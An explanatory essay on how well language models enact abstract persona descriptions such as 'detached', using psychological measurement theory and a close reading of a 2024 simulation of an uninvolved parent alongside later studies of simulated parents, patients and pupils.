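# Whether language models can enact abstract psychological descriptions such as "detached" or "limited communication"

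## What it means to enact a psychological construct

Users often ask chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to reply as somebody else, such as a strict examiner or an easy-going flatmate. Researchers do this to simulate patients or survey respondents, and companies do it to give a product a recognisable manner. Many of these instructions rely on an adjective such as "detached", "agreeable" or "uninvolved", which describes a psychological quality without naming anything to do. The model has to supply the behaviour itself, and that behaviour does not always fit the description. In a 2024 simulation, a model playing a parent was instructed to "remain detached" but wrote long, helpful replies.

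Whether such a reply is a failure depends on what detachment is and what would count as showing it. Psychologists faced this problem with people decades before chat models existed, and they developed most of the tools for thinking about it.

### Constructs and indicators

In psychology, a construct is a quality, such as detachment, that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), treats a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in their test performance. A construct's meaning lies in statements that people with the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y "with a stated probability". Some constructs, like cheerfulness, come in degrees. An indicator is an observable act or feature of text that serves as evidence of a construct.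 Asking no follow-up questions and answering a long message with one line are both indicators of detachment.

A single indicator rarely shows which construct a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. If the scores also track how tense a student seems to his fraternity brothers and how badly he thinks under painful electric shocks, but are unrelated to his social class or career plans, anxiety is the better interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that relates constructs to one another and to observable things a nomological network, and argued that a construct has only as much meaning as its network gives it.

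When the network is thin, people can use the same word for different things. One psychologist may take "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will then persuade the first that it does not. "Detached" is ambiguous in the same way in a prompt. It could mean a referee's calm or a neglectful parent's absence, and a reply that suits one reading won't suit the other. The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

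### One trait, many acts

A more concrete way to tie constructs to behaviour is to count acts. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) argue that calling Mary arrogant means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period, relative to a norm. The acts need not look alike. Their examples of aloof acts include giving a monosyllabic answer to someone who starts a conversation, gazing into the fireplace while others chat, declining an invitation to a large party and visiting a museum alone.

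*The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* (Buss and Craik, 1981) built a list of aloof acts by asking undergraduates to think of the most aloof people they knew and write down things those people had done. Aloofness had looked like a hard case for this method because it might consist mostly of things a person does not do, and the students' nominations yielded only 89 usable acts. Eight personality psychologists supplied another 11 to make a hundred. Other students then rated how good an example of aloofness each act was. The acts rated near the top included omissions, such as ignoring an acquaintance in the street, as well as things people actively do, such as hiding in the bedroom when visitors arrive or telling a friend that one has no time for her.

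Raters agree more about some trait words than others. The average correlation between two raters was .42 for aloof acts but .12 for agreeable ones, partly because nearly all the agreeable acts on the list were rated as middling examples of the trait. An instruction to "be agreeable" may therefore be vaguer than it sounds.

The acts within a category also correlate only weakly with one another. Among 100 students who reported which aloof acts they had performed, the average correlation between two acts was .07, so whether somebody stares into fireplaces barely predicts whether she goes to museums alone. A total over many acts is much more reliable. If k acts have an average intercorrelation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of their total as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at .07, reliability rises from .07 for one act to about .65 for 25 acts and .88 for 100, close to the .89 that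 Buss and Craik reported.

Prediction follows the same pattern. In the 1981 study, single aloof acts had average correlations of −.07 and −.08 with questionnaire scales of sociability and affiliation. A count of the 25 most typical aloof acts correlated at −.36 and −.39, while a count of the 25 least typical ones had correlations close to zero. The choice of acts therefore matters, as well as the number counted. The students were reporting their own conduct from memory, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the idea has held up fairly well. In *Laying personality BARE*, Elleman, Condon and Revelle (2020) published a revised list of acts and found that their frequencies improve prediction beyond ordinary trait questions.

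On this view, a trait word summarises acts but does not explain them. Saying that a woman gave an order because she is dominant adds nothing to the report that she gave it. A persona prompt gives the adjective before there are any acts to summarise, so the model has to choose acts from a category of a hundred or more dissimilar ones. Two replies with nothing in common may therefore both be faithful to "aloof", and the absence of any one act is poor evidence that the model has failed to enact the trait.

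### Chat models and persona prompts

During pretraining, a chat model learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it can then continue text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and rewarding the replies that human raters or other models score highly. The resulting model has a default assistant character, which is the helpful and engaged manner it shows when nobody has assigned it a persona.

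A persona prompt is text that describes who a model should be or what traits it should have, usually placed before the conversation. A model enacts the description when it behaves as the description implies, which is different from describing itself in those terms. Few-shot prompting is an alternative that puts sample replies in the prompt for the model to imitate, such as four short e-mails from a reserved person instead of the word "reserved".

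Many persona prompts take their vocabulary from the Big Five, the most widely used scheme of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend et al., 2026) describes how psychologists started with a list of about 18,000 terms and spent half a century reducing it with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together.

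Models seem to have learned much of how trait words relate to one another. Geng and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable, from the internal activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The pattern of which traits go together inside the model correlated at .77 with the pattern in millions of ratings that volunteers had given to fictional characters. So when a model plays a trait badly, it is probably not because it does not know what the trait word means. The result is weak evidence of how often a model plays a trait well, though, because the researchers kept only replies in which a second model, acting as judge, rated the trait as strongly expressed.

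### Self-description, text and choice

Prompting a model to act as a reserved colleague may change how it describes itself, such as in its answers to a personality questionnaire. Researchers call these answers self-reports, and questionnaire studies of models often measure nothing else. The prompt may also change how a judge perceives the model's text. Finally, it may change the model's choices, such as whether it accepts an invitation, volunteers information or lets a conversation end.

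A model's words and actions can suggest different traits. Psychologists have long inferred people's traits from both the acts they repeatedly perform and the words they use. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks step by step, describes agents in the same two ways and labels their steps with a scheme of 10 groups and 46 kinds of action. Words and actions are harder to separate in ordinary chat, where everything a model does is text, but they can still differ. A reply can be cool and clipped in every sentence and still answer each question in full, offer several suggestions and invite more questions. Whether a reader calls that reply reserved depends on whether they judge its tone or count its offers of help.

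Judges introduce their own errors. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reanalysed ratings that schoolchildren had given one another. Courtesy ratings correlated at .74 with honesty ratings, but at only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The method of measurement affected the scores far more than the trait did. One likely reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every particular rating. A judge that scores replies for reserve could similarly be responding to general unpleasantness. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a set of behavioural tasks for models, uses a model as judge and reports high agreement with human annotators, but warns that the scores still depend on the choice of judge, prompt and scoring rubric.

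### Four tests of fidelity

Fidelity is how well the enacted behaviour matches the construct in the description. It has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a model is prompted to play a reserved colleague, and a co-worker asks how the weekend was.

To enact a construct, a model has to change the behaviours that indicate it. In the reply "I keep to myself, mostly, but we drove to the coast, my sister got engaged, and how was yours?", the speaker claims to be reserved but discloses a good deal and asks a question back. An evaluator should choose the indicators beforehand and prefer typical ones, since marginal acts predicted little in the study of aloofness. The evaluator also needs a norm to measure against. The obvious one for a model is its own behaviour without the persona prompt, though a comparison with real colleagues would be a better test of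 realism.

The result must also be distinguishable from similar constructs. The reply "What business is that of yours?" is brief and discloses nothing, so it would score as reserved on a count of disclosures, but it is hostile. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions", and pointed out that a measure can fail by correlating too highly with something it should differ from. Some overlap between reserve and hostility is to be expected, since similar traits overlap in people. In Buss and Craik's data, students who reported many typical aloof acts also tended to report many quarrelsome ones (r = .46), although a general tendency to answer "yes" may have inflated the figure. A reserved persona should still show some sign of reserve that hostility would not produce equally well.

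An enactment also needs the right strength. If the colleague is asked which room the meeting is in and answers, "I would rather not get into that," the reply is reserved, but far too strongly so. Prompts seldom state a degree, so the sensible reading of "reserved" is an ordinary amount of reserve, which leaves room for sociable behaviour. The average student in the same data had performed 53 per cent of the aloof acts and 67 per cent of the gregarious ones. If aloofness and gregariousness were true opposites, the tallies of their most typical acts should have correlated at −1.00, but they correlated at −.13. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that too close a match between test scores and group labels is suspicious, because real groups overlap. If every reply of a "reserved" persona could be told apart from every reply of an "outgoing" one, the two would probably be caricatures.

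Finally, the behaviour has to last and carry over into new situations. Twenty messages later, someone from another team suggests lunch, and the colleague replies, "Yes! I'll bring the photos from my birthday, you have to see them." Researchers call the weakening of an assigned persona over a conversation persona drift. One such reply does not establish drift, since reserved people are sometimes expansive. Buss and Craik judged consistency by counting acts. By their measure, a person is consistently aloof if she keeps her rank among others from one period to the next, even when the particular acts change. They also proposed counting the number of different situations in which the acts occur, because one person may be dominant only at home and another everywhere. Judging whether a model kept its persona therefore requires sampling many replies in several settings.

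### How consistent people are

Human data offer a baseline for how much consistency it is fair to ask of a language model. Psychologists usually express the link between a trait and behaviour as a correlation, r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compare 11 models with human figures and say that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about .20, or 4 per cent of the variation. That is at the low end of the estimates. The psychologist Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book started a long debate over whether traits matter, put the usual figure between .20 and .30, and a later writer raised the upper limit to .40, according to Funder (2009) in *Persons, behaviors and situations*.

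Single kinds of behaviour also correlate weakly across situations. *Integrative Science of the Person* describes how Theodore Newcomb used daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table, and found an average correlation of about .14 from one situation to another.

Intentions about a specific act predict it better than broad traits do. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 48 tests and found an average correlation of .47 between what people said they intended and what they later did, which is about 22 per cent of the variation. The gain comes largely from matching the question to the act. On a Big Five item, people rate whether they see themselves as cautious, while on an intention item they rate whether they intend to turn over the cards carefully in a particular game. The .47 is probably somewhat too high, because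 many of the studies relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Intention and a sense of control over the act together explained 31 per cent of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but 20 per cent when researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records.

Traits are still real. Funder notes that correlations of .30 to .40 are about as large as some of the best-known effects of situations on behaviour, and large enough to predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time. But people who really are reserved are far from uniformly reserved, so it would be unfair to expect one adjective to determine every reply a model writes.

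The human figures do not transfer directly to models. *ActTraitBench* cautions that models may not have personality constructs in the way people do, in which case a link between trait and behaviour that holds for humans is only a rough guide. The figures also describe people going about their lives, without being asked to display a trait. A persona prompt is more like a direction to an actor, and one would expect an actor told to be "reserved" to show more of that trait than a correlation of .20 suggests. The human evidence is a reason to tolerate a few lapses, but not much of a reason to excuse a model whose behaviour barely changes under an explicit instruction.

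## The simulated parent who was told to remain detached

The detached parent comes from *Simulating Family Conversations Using LLMs* (Ye and Gao, 2024), which demonstrates a way to study conversations that nobody could ethically stage with real families, such as harsh discipline. Ye and Gao had one copy of a chat model play a parent and another play a child, and recorded their conversation. They did not try to explain why a model might play a parenting style badly, but they printed their prompts and several of the replies, so a reader can compare the replies with the prompts.

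### Four kinds of parent

Psychologists usually describe parenting with a typology that grew out of Diana Baumrind's work in the 1960s. It combines demandingness, or how much a parent expects of a child, with responsiveness, or how readily the parent reacts to what the child needs and wants. *The Influence of Parent Media Use, Parent Attitude on Media* summarises a version in which authoritative parents are high on both, authoritarian parents are demanding but unresponsive, and permissive parents are undemanding but highly responsive. Neglectful parents, whom Ye and Gao call uninvolved, are low on both. A permissive parent and an uninvolved one may therefore allow a child the same freedoms but differ in how much they respond.

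Ye and Gao wrote a paragraph of instructions for each parenting style. Their uninvolved parent gives the child a lot of freedom and "normally stays out of the way". This parent meets basic needs "while generally remaining detached from your child's life" and keeps "a limited amount of communication". The parent also has no particular disciplining style, offers little nurturing and expects little or nothing. The permissive parent also expects little and rarely disciplines, but is "warm, nurturing" and open to conversation.

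The prompts for the two demanding styles list more actions. An authoritative parent should explain the reasons for discipline and ask open-ended questions. An authoritarian parent should insist on the rules, refuse to negotiate and meet any deviation with disapproval or punishment. All four prompts end with an instruction to use everyday language and always respond as the parent, so even the uninvolved parent has to answer every message.

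### How the simulation worked

Ye and Gao used Mixtral-8x7b-instruct, an open model that they ran in compressed form on a laptop, and GPT-4-turbo, which was then OpenAI's leading model. Newer models have since replaced both. Each conversation began with an instruction to the child to say something to the parent. The two then took turns until the parent closed the conversation, for a total of twelve messages. No message could exceed 200 tokens, about 150 words.

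The researchers also tested three memory conditions, in which a model received only the other speaker's last message, the whole conversation so far, or the four earlier statements closest in meaning to the last message. They ran five conversations for every combination of model, style and memory condition, or 120 in all. They then ran 30 more in the uninvolved style with few-shot prompting, giving the simulated parent five sample replies, which brought the total to 150.

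Their analysis was mainly qualitative. They read the conversations, described what they saw and counted words, but used no independent raters or scoring scheme. They also did not simulate a parent without a persona for comparison.

### What the parents did

Most of the parents behaved roughly as their prompts described. The authoritarian parent set firm limits and wanted tasks finished before discussing the child's requests. The authoritative parent usually agreed to a request, then replied in detail and asked about the child's state of mind. The permissive parent agreed quickly and cheerfully.

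The uninvolved parent was less convincing. Its replies were relatively short overall, but it sometimes answered the child's questions in detail or asked its own, and Ye and Gao could not clearly distinguish the style from the permissive one. The problem came mainly from Mixtral, whose uninvolved parents wrote long, helpful replies. GPT-4-turbo's replies were shorter and less responsive, and Ye and Gao judged them generally good even without examples.

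The simulated children made it harder for Mixtral to play an uninvolved parent. Whatever the parent's style, most of Mixtral's conversations opened with the child asking for help with maths homework. Some of the children's messages contained several requests at once, including one that asked about multiplying fractions, last night's basketball game and joining the school team. Some conversations ended in long stretches of calculation. Mixtral's uninvolved parent therefore mostly faced direct requests for help with schoolwork, which are also among the most common things people ask of a chat model.

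Conversations drifted from topic to topic when the models saw only the last message. They were more coherent when the models could also see earlier messages, but Ye and Gao do not report whether this memory made the uninvolved parent more or less detached.

The five sample replies had a much clearer effect. With them, Mixtral's uninvolved parents wrote shorter answers and stopped asking about the child's feelings or the details of the child's day. GPT-4-turbo's replies also became shorter and followed the prompt more closely, though they had less room to improve. It is unclear from the paper whether the examples were added to the original description or replaced it. If they replaced it, the comparison is between a description and a set of examples, and does not show what examples add to a description.

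### Two replies compared

Ye and Gao print one Mixtral reply from each version of the uninvolved parent. In the 74-word reply from the version without examples, the parent offers to try to help with the maths homework and suggests that they "figure it out together". The child has also mentioned a puppy. The parent does not remember seeing it on their walk, but says "I understand how you feel" and agrees that puppies can be cute. The parent says they will have to see about getting a dog, because it is a big responsibility.

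The reply does badly on the four tests of fidelity. Typical signs of an uninvolved parent would include brief answers, few offers and little interest in feelings, and the reply has none of them. Only its lack of questions fits the role. It also fails to distinguish the uninvolved parent from warmer ones. A permissive parent could have written most of it, and the remark about responsibility sounds more like the authoritative parent, who gives reasons. The detachment is also far too weak. A single reply cannot show whether a persona lasts, but Ye and Gao present this one as an example of a pattern.

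The reply with examples is 22 words long. The parent begins "Sure, I will help you with your homework", says they did not watch the game, and puts off ice cream until "some other time". The length is right, and the parent no longer sounds sympathetic or like a playmate. The parent is also civil, so the detachment does not become hostility. The degree of detachment seems about right too, if the aim is ordinary uninvolvement.

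The content has changed less than the tone. The parent still takes up each subject in turn and promises to help. The promise is firmer than before, since "I can try to help" has become "I will help", and the two parents make the same number of offers. The promise could still fit a detached parent if homework counts as one of the child's basic needs, which the prompt tells the parent to meet, or if this parent says yes and then forgets. Nothing in the text specifically supports either reading.

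The comparison has other weaknesses. The two replies answer different messages, and Ye and Gao chose both. Neither reply contains a question, so the claim that examples removed the questions depends on the rest of the conversations, and they don't report how often questions appeared before and after.

### What the word counts add

The closest thing to a measurement in the study is a list of the 50 most common words for each style and model. Each list combines the two conditions in which the models could look back at the conversation. Adding up the 50 counts also gives a rough idea of how much each parent wrote.

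| | Mixtral, uninvolved | Mixtral, permissive | GPT-4-turbo, uninvolved | GPT-4-turbo, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | 46 | 42 | not in the top 50 | not in the top 50 |
| "we" | 85 | 155 | 18 | 157 |
| "together" | 25 | 62 | not in the top 50 | 22 |
| Sum of the 50 counts | about 2,650 | about 3,220 | about 890 | about 3,150 |

Mixtral's detached parent used the word "help" slightly more often than its warm and friendly one, and adjusting for length would widen the gap because the detached parent wrote less. This is weak evidence that Mixtral failed to enact detachment, because a word count does not distinguish offers of help from refusals, and use of this word depends heavily on the topic. It appears in none of GPT-4-turbo's four lists, even for the authoritative parent, probably because GPT-4-turbo's families talked more about things like baking, ice cream and the park. Mixtral's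 children kept asking for help with maths, and a parent of any style would tend to repeat the word when answering.

"We" is a somewhat better clue, since it often refers to parent and child doing something together. As a share of the 50 counts, it fell by about a third between Mixtral's permissive and uninvolved parents, and by about three-fifths between GPT-4-turbo's. Judging by the total of those counts, GPT-4-turbo's uninvolved parent wrote less than a third as much as its permissive one, while Mixtral's wrote about four-fifths as much. So Mixtral did respond to the description, but only slightly.

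### Why the parent kept helping

Ye and Gao attribute the lengthy replies to "the abstract nature of psychological constructs", which they think makes it hard for models to generate relevant content. Other parts of their study fit this explanation poorly. They chose the uninvolved style for the few-shot runs because they thought it had "easy and clear characteristics", such as limited communication and no style of discipline. The permissive prompt, which mentions warmth and nurturing, is at least as abstract, yet Mixtral played that parent without difficulty. GPT-4-turbo also managed to play the uninvolved parent from an identical description.

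Mixtral's behavior has at least four possible explanations: the description was abstract, the instruction asked the model to do less, post-training gave it an assistant's manner, or the model was weak. More than one may apply, and the study cannot separate them.

Abstract wording could still have contributed to the result. Unlike "ask open-ended questions", "detached" leaves the model to decide what to do. But the uninvolved prompt also included "a limited amount of communication", which is close to an instruction about length, even without a number, and Mixtral mostly failed to follow it.

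The uninvolved prompt also differs in that nearly every line tells the parent to do less. The parent is to communicate, nurture and expect less, and to discipline in no particular way. Yet the simulation requires a reply to every message, so the model must write something when it has been given almost nothing to do. This would explain why the uninvolved style went wrong when the equally abstract permissive style did not. If so, Mixtral would have managed an abstract word that calls for more activity, such as "exuberant", and would have struggled even with a concrete instruction to hold back, though Ye and Gao tested neither.

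The assistant's trained agreeableness may also work against detachment. Kimani Cross and Santos (2026), who built a system called ConvoDojo for practising difficult conversations, contrast the pushback they want from a simulated partner with the agreeable responses that models give by default. A child asking for help with fractions would draw out that default strongly. The word lists for the authoritarian parents also contain a hint of it. "Let" appears 70 times and "together" 26 times in Mixtral's list, even though the prompt describes these parents' communication as one-way. Neither word makes GPT-4-turbo's list. Still, Mixtral's authoritarian parents did set limits and put chores first, so the trained agreeableness did not prevent the model from playing an unsympathetic character who had something definite to do.

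The simplest explanation is that Mixtral was not capable enough. Its other problems suggest this: the children it simulated kept returning to mathematics, its speakers jumped between unrelated topics within one message, and emojis appeared in 19 of its 75 conversations, against 8 of 75 for GPT-4-turbo. But a lack of ability does not explain why Mixtral made the parent kind rather than rude or incoherent. The two models also came from different companies with different post-training, so the contrast between them could reflect their trained manner as much as their ability.

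Mixtral could evidently write a curt reply when given few-shot examples, so it lacked a way of getting from the description to the reply. This only slightly narrows the possible explanations, because examples should help under all four. They replace an abstract word with specific acts, show the model how little to write, move it away from its usual manner and make the task easier for a weak model. Telling the explanations apart requires changing one thing at a time, and later researchers came closer to that by removing the action words from persona prompts.

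### Parenting simulations since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the uninvolved prompt on a current model. Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *SafeTalkCoach*, where they compared their own system for simulating conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health with several earlier ones, including Ye and Gao's. They ran Ye and Gao's framework on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with the full conversation in memory and no sample replies. They replaced the four parenting styles with mothers and fathers who held traditional or progressive attitudes.

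The parents in Ye and Gao's framework averaged 140 words a turn, compared with 47 in SafeTalkCoach. A judge model rated them the warmest of any system in the comparison, at 4.96 out of 5, and the least natural. The researchers checked 20 of these dialogues by hand and found that the parent gave too much information in every one. Some of the printed replies break off mid-sentence, which suggests that the 200-token limit still applied and that the replies would otherwise have been longer.

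None of these parents were told to be distant, so their warmth doesn't mean the persona failed. The figures are closer to the baseline that the original study lacked, since they indicate how a simulated parent talks when the prompt does not ask for detachment. The teenagers are better evidence, because Tabarsi and colleagues added personas for them, some "dismissive or resistant" towards such conversations. The framework still often produced children who were open and engaged. The children averaged 69 words a turn, and in one of the printed dialogues the child thanks her mother for the talk and asks for more tips.

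SafeTalkCoach handles reluctance with a number. Each child has an engagement score from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 mean disengaged, and the system draws a new score at every turn from a bell curve. The centre of the curve moves according to

μₜ = 0.7 μₜ₋₁ + 0.3 êₜ

where μₜ₋₁ is the centre at the previous turn and êₜ is an estimate of how engaged the child should be after the parent's latest message. Open-ended questions and signs of care raise the estimate, and hostile language lowers it. A dismissive child starts at 0, and the centre can never rise above a ceiling that the system picks at random between 1.0 and 1.8. One kind word therefore cannot win the child over. Children in this system averaged 21 words a turn and wrote things like "Can we not talk about this right now?" The system differs from Ye and Gao's in many other ways, so the score cannot take all the credit. When Tabarsi and colleagues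 removed it, the judge's rating for naturalness slipped from 2.97 to 2.90 out of 3, but they did not measure how resistant the children remained.

Other work on simulated parents has mostly avoided the uninvolved style. In *Simulating Parenting Styles with Generative AI* (2025), ChatGPT-4 produced questionnaire scores, not conversations, for 600 imaginary parents. The scores matched the research literature, with authoritarian parenting highest among fathers of children with ADHD, for instance, but a synthesis of that literature had guided the model. In *Role-Playing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Support Framework for Detecting and Addressing Family Communication Bias* (2025), simulated parents received feedback on their dialogues with a child. Human raters then saw several of them reflect on what they had said and recognise their own bias. These parents became more involved, which is presumably easier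 for a chat model than becoming less involved.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2025) found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o came close to the words and single utterances of real children and caregivers but were worse at reproducing the course of a conversation. The models varied less than people do and exaggerated how closely the two speakers align with each other. A model that exaggerates alignment would be poorly suited to playing a parent who is barely paying attention.

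Teacher training uses simulated parents, but they need to be difficult and still responsive, because a parent who hardly answers would be poor practice. Education Week (2026) describes a programme in Macon, Georgia, in which new teachers practise on animated parents while a mentor can "adjust the sassiness" to make them more defensive or angry. Monash University's *Simulating Parent-Teacher interviews with GenAI* describes a similar tool with varied emotional responses. Its designer took 20 sample parents to schools to ask whether they were realistic.

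Better evidence on withdrawn characters comes from simulations outside the family. *TutorUp* (2025) prompted models to play disengaged students so that tutors could practise on them. The simulated students generally kept to their assigned personalities, though not always, and two participants found them "too smart". *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes simulated patients designed to resist advice. One trainee counsellor called them "very cold". Another felt that the patient had learned to refuse every suggestion, "but in the nicest way possible". Mixtral's 22-word parent did almost the reverse, sounding indifferent but agreeing to help.

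Coldness itself no longer seems very hard for language models to portray. Fu (2026), in *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"*, had the model DeepSeek-V3 play four eight-year-old boys in eight school situations, such as a shove during an argument or an unattended pencil case. One boy, Bailey, is calculating and feels no sympathy for the children he pushes aside. Fu scored the boys' behaviour on 32 indicators over 1,920 runs. The aggressive boys scored very differently from a kind, even-tempered one, and the differences persisted when Fu repeated the runs with new random seeds.

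The model playing Bailey had much more detailed instructions than Mixtral had for the parent. Bailey's profile is several paragraphs long and includes numerical ratings for traits such as empathy. It also explains how he interprets an accident and why he does not bother to retaliate, and some of the eight situations involve harm that might have been accidental. Part of the difference between the boys therefore comes from a model following fairly specific directions. Bailey also makes plans, charms his classmates and helps people when it improves his standing, so a model can play him well without having to say less.

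## Detachment, reticence and silence as instructions to do less

The word "detached" fits both Fu's calculating schoolboy and Ye and Gao's uninvolved parent, but a model playing the parent mostly has to leave things out. This is awkward to ask of a chat model, partly because "detached" is ambiguous and partly because of how chat works.

### What "detached" can mean

Suppose a man messages four people to say that he did not get the job he wanted. An emotionally cold friend feels little for him and replies, "Then they found somebody better." A careers adviser may feel sorry for him but keeps her feelings out of her work. She replies, "Thank you for telling me. I'll send you three more vacancies on Monday." His father, who has never followed his career, kindly asks, "Which job was that?" His cousin leaves the message unread. She avoids nearly everybody and takes little pleasure in company, which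 is roughly what psychiatrists mean by detachment as a personality trait.

Research on close relationships adds a narrower quality, avoidant attachment. *Chatting Up Attachment* (Soares, McCurdy and colleagues, 2024) describes it as discomfort with closeness and a tendency to keep emotional distance. A person might show it with a partner but not with colleagues.

These people differ even on the simplest indicators. The adviser is detached but offers help. The father asks a question, which an evaluator counting questions would take as a sign of interest, even though it shows how little he knows about his son. If a prompt says only "detached", the model has to pick one kind of detachment, and an evaluator with another kind in mind will record a failure. Ye and Gao's prompt was clearer than most because "detached from your child's life" points to the father's kind, though a parent who followed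 it could still be pleasant.

The same omission can also have opposite motives. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, asked 12 trained volunteers to chat with a simulated client in distress. After the client gave a non-committal answer, one volunteer chose not to ask a follow-up question and later explained, "I didn't want to probe again." The researchers interpreted this as restraint out of respect for the client's boundaries. The transcript would look the same if the volunteer had not asked because they were bored.

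### Short replies and cold replies

Short replies can be warm or cold, so length is a poor measure of detachment, even though it is easy to specify and count. Suppose the man who missed out on the job tells his flatmate. She could reply warmly, "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I'm cooking tonight, eat with me." A cold reply of about the same length would be "Noted. Your half of the rent is due on Friday."

The third reply is long and cold: "The firm had two hundred applicants, so the result was always likely. You can request written feedback within thirty days, though it rarely changes anything. Your half of the rent is due on Friday, as the lease makes no allowance for changes in employment. The boiler engineer comes on Thursday between nine and one, and somebody has to be in." It is about six times as long as the others and gives some useful information, but it shows no interest in how he feels. A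 reader would group it with the other cold reply, but a word count would separate them because the other one is short.

Sim and colleagues' study simulated a client with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. The client's messages averaged 28 words, slightly fewer than the 30 that the human volunteers wrote. Yet some of the mental health professionals who reviewed the conversations found the client overly detailed, and one volunteer remarked that "Real people don't speak in paragraphs". A stricter length limit might not have helped, because the reviewers were objecting to how complete and orderly the messages were.

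The client's messages were also unusually even in length. Their length was only weakly correlated with the length of the volunteer's messages (r = .18), and the correlation was moderate in only three of the 12 conversations. A reticent person would probably vary more, giving one-word answers on some subjects and opening up on others.

### Why "less" is hard to carry out

"A limited amount of communication" does not specify a length. A model that would normally write 150 words could comply by writing 100, or by writing four. Giving a number settles the length but not the content. For example, Mixtral's 22-word reply as the parent included a promise to help with the homework. A cap enforced by software is cruder, because it cuts the text off at a certain point, even mid-sentence, without making the model plan a shorter reply.

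Most signs of withdrawal are also absences, such as a question not asked or a story not told, and a single absence is weak evidence. If a model with no persona ends half its replies with a question, one reply without a question is little evidence of detachment. Six in a row would occur once in 64 times (½⁶) if the replies were independent, though replies in one conversation rarely are. An absence also counts only where the missing behavior would have been expected, so a reply to "Thanks, bye" that asks no question is not evidence of detachment.

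Most chat systems call the model once for every message and display whatever it writes, so the model can't leave a message unread as a detached person might. It can write "I don't want to talk about it", but that discloses something and keeps the conversation going.

Simulated patients usually cannot even pause before they answer. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, trainee counsellors practised on simulated patients, and the software sent the patients' replies almost instantly. A patient instructed to express reluctance could therefore do so only in words. Several trainees felt rushed, and one said, "you feel a kind of pressure to respond back".

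### Telling a model what not to do

Designers often try to avoid these problems with prohibitions. The evidence on how well prohibitions work in character prompts is patchy, because designers tend to change many instructions at once.

One prohibition worked better than a description of character. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases and a chair made the final decision. The chair and most of the other agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One version gave an autocratic chair rules of conduct, including "You do not set out elaborate contingencies." Another described only the chair's traits, such as an inclination to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. The chair dropped its fallback plans under the rules but not under the trait description. The prohibition made clear which part of a written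 plan to leave out.

A vaguer negative instruction in *TutorUp* seems to have had less effect. The prompt for its simulated pupils, which also ran on GPT-4o, described them as "not exceptionally quick to understand the problem", yet two of the tutors who practised with them found them too smart. Two complaints are weak evidence, but the wording rules out only exceptionally quick pupils, so a model could follow it exactly while playing a fairly able child.

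The patients in the counselling study were similarly instructed, "Don't be so self-aware or good at recognizing your own problems". Their prompts also included positive directions, such as to greet encouragement with hesitation and to express reluctance to open up. Trainees generally found the patients convincing, but nobody tested which instruction was responsible. None of these researchers compared a prohibition with the same request in positive form, such as "do not write more than one sentence" with "reply in one sentence". When a model fails to follow a "do not" instruction, the cause could therefore be the negative wording, the vagueness of the request or a conflict with the rest of the prompt.

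### Clients who open up too soon

Trainee counsellors need practice with people who are slow to talk and reluctant to change, so developers of simulated clients have good reason to notice when a model plays a client who opens up or changes too easily.

In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built SimPatient, an animated patient who drinks too much. It lets counsellors practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The patient ran on GPT-4o. The analysis covered ten professional counsellors and eight students, who each had three ten-minute sessions with the same patient.

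They liked the system and rated the realism of the patient's changes 7.9 out of 10 on average. But several wanted more resistance and ambivalence, and a professional complained of "the perfection of the client". Some responses also felt mechanical when the patient was not assertive enough or failed to lie convincingly about what had happened between sessions.

Each patient also had an assigned Myers-Briggs personality type, which specifies, among other things, whether someone is an introvert or an extravert. After the sessions, 94 per cent of the counsellors correctly identified the patient's gender and 72 per cent the occupation, but their guesses at personality type were not significantly better than chance. With 18 people choosing among 16 types, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that the assigned type was not obvious after half an hour of conversation.

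Sim and colleagues found similar problems with their distressed client. Six mental health professionals each watched recordings of two conversations, and several thought the client lacked the hesitation, resistance and brooding they would expect from somebody in distress. One called the client "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. In one conversation the client asked outright for help and accepted the first suggestion. In another it asked the volunteer how they were doing, reversing the roles. However, one professional thought the client's wish for concrete next steps was realistic.

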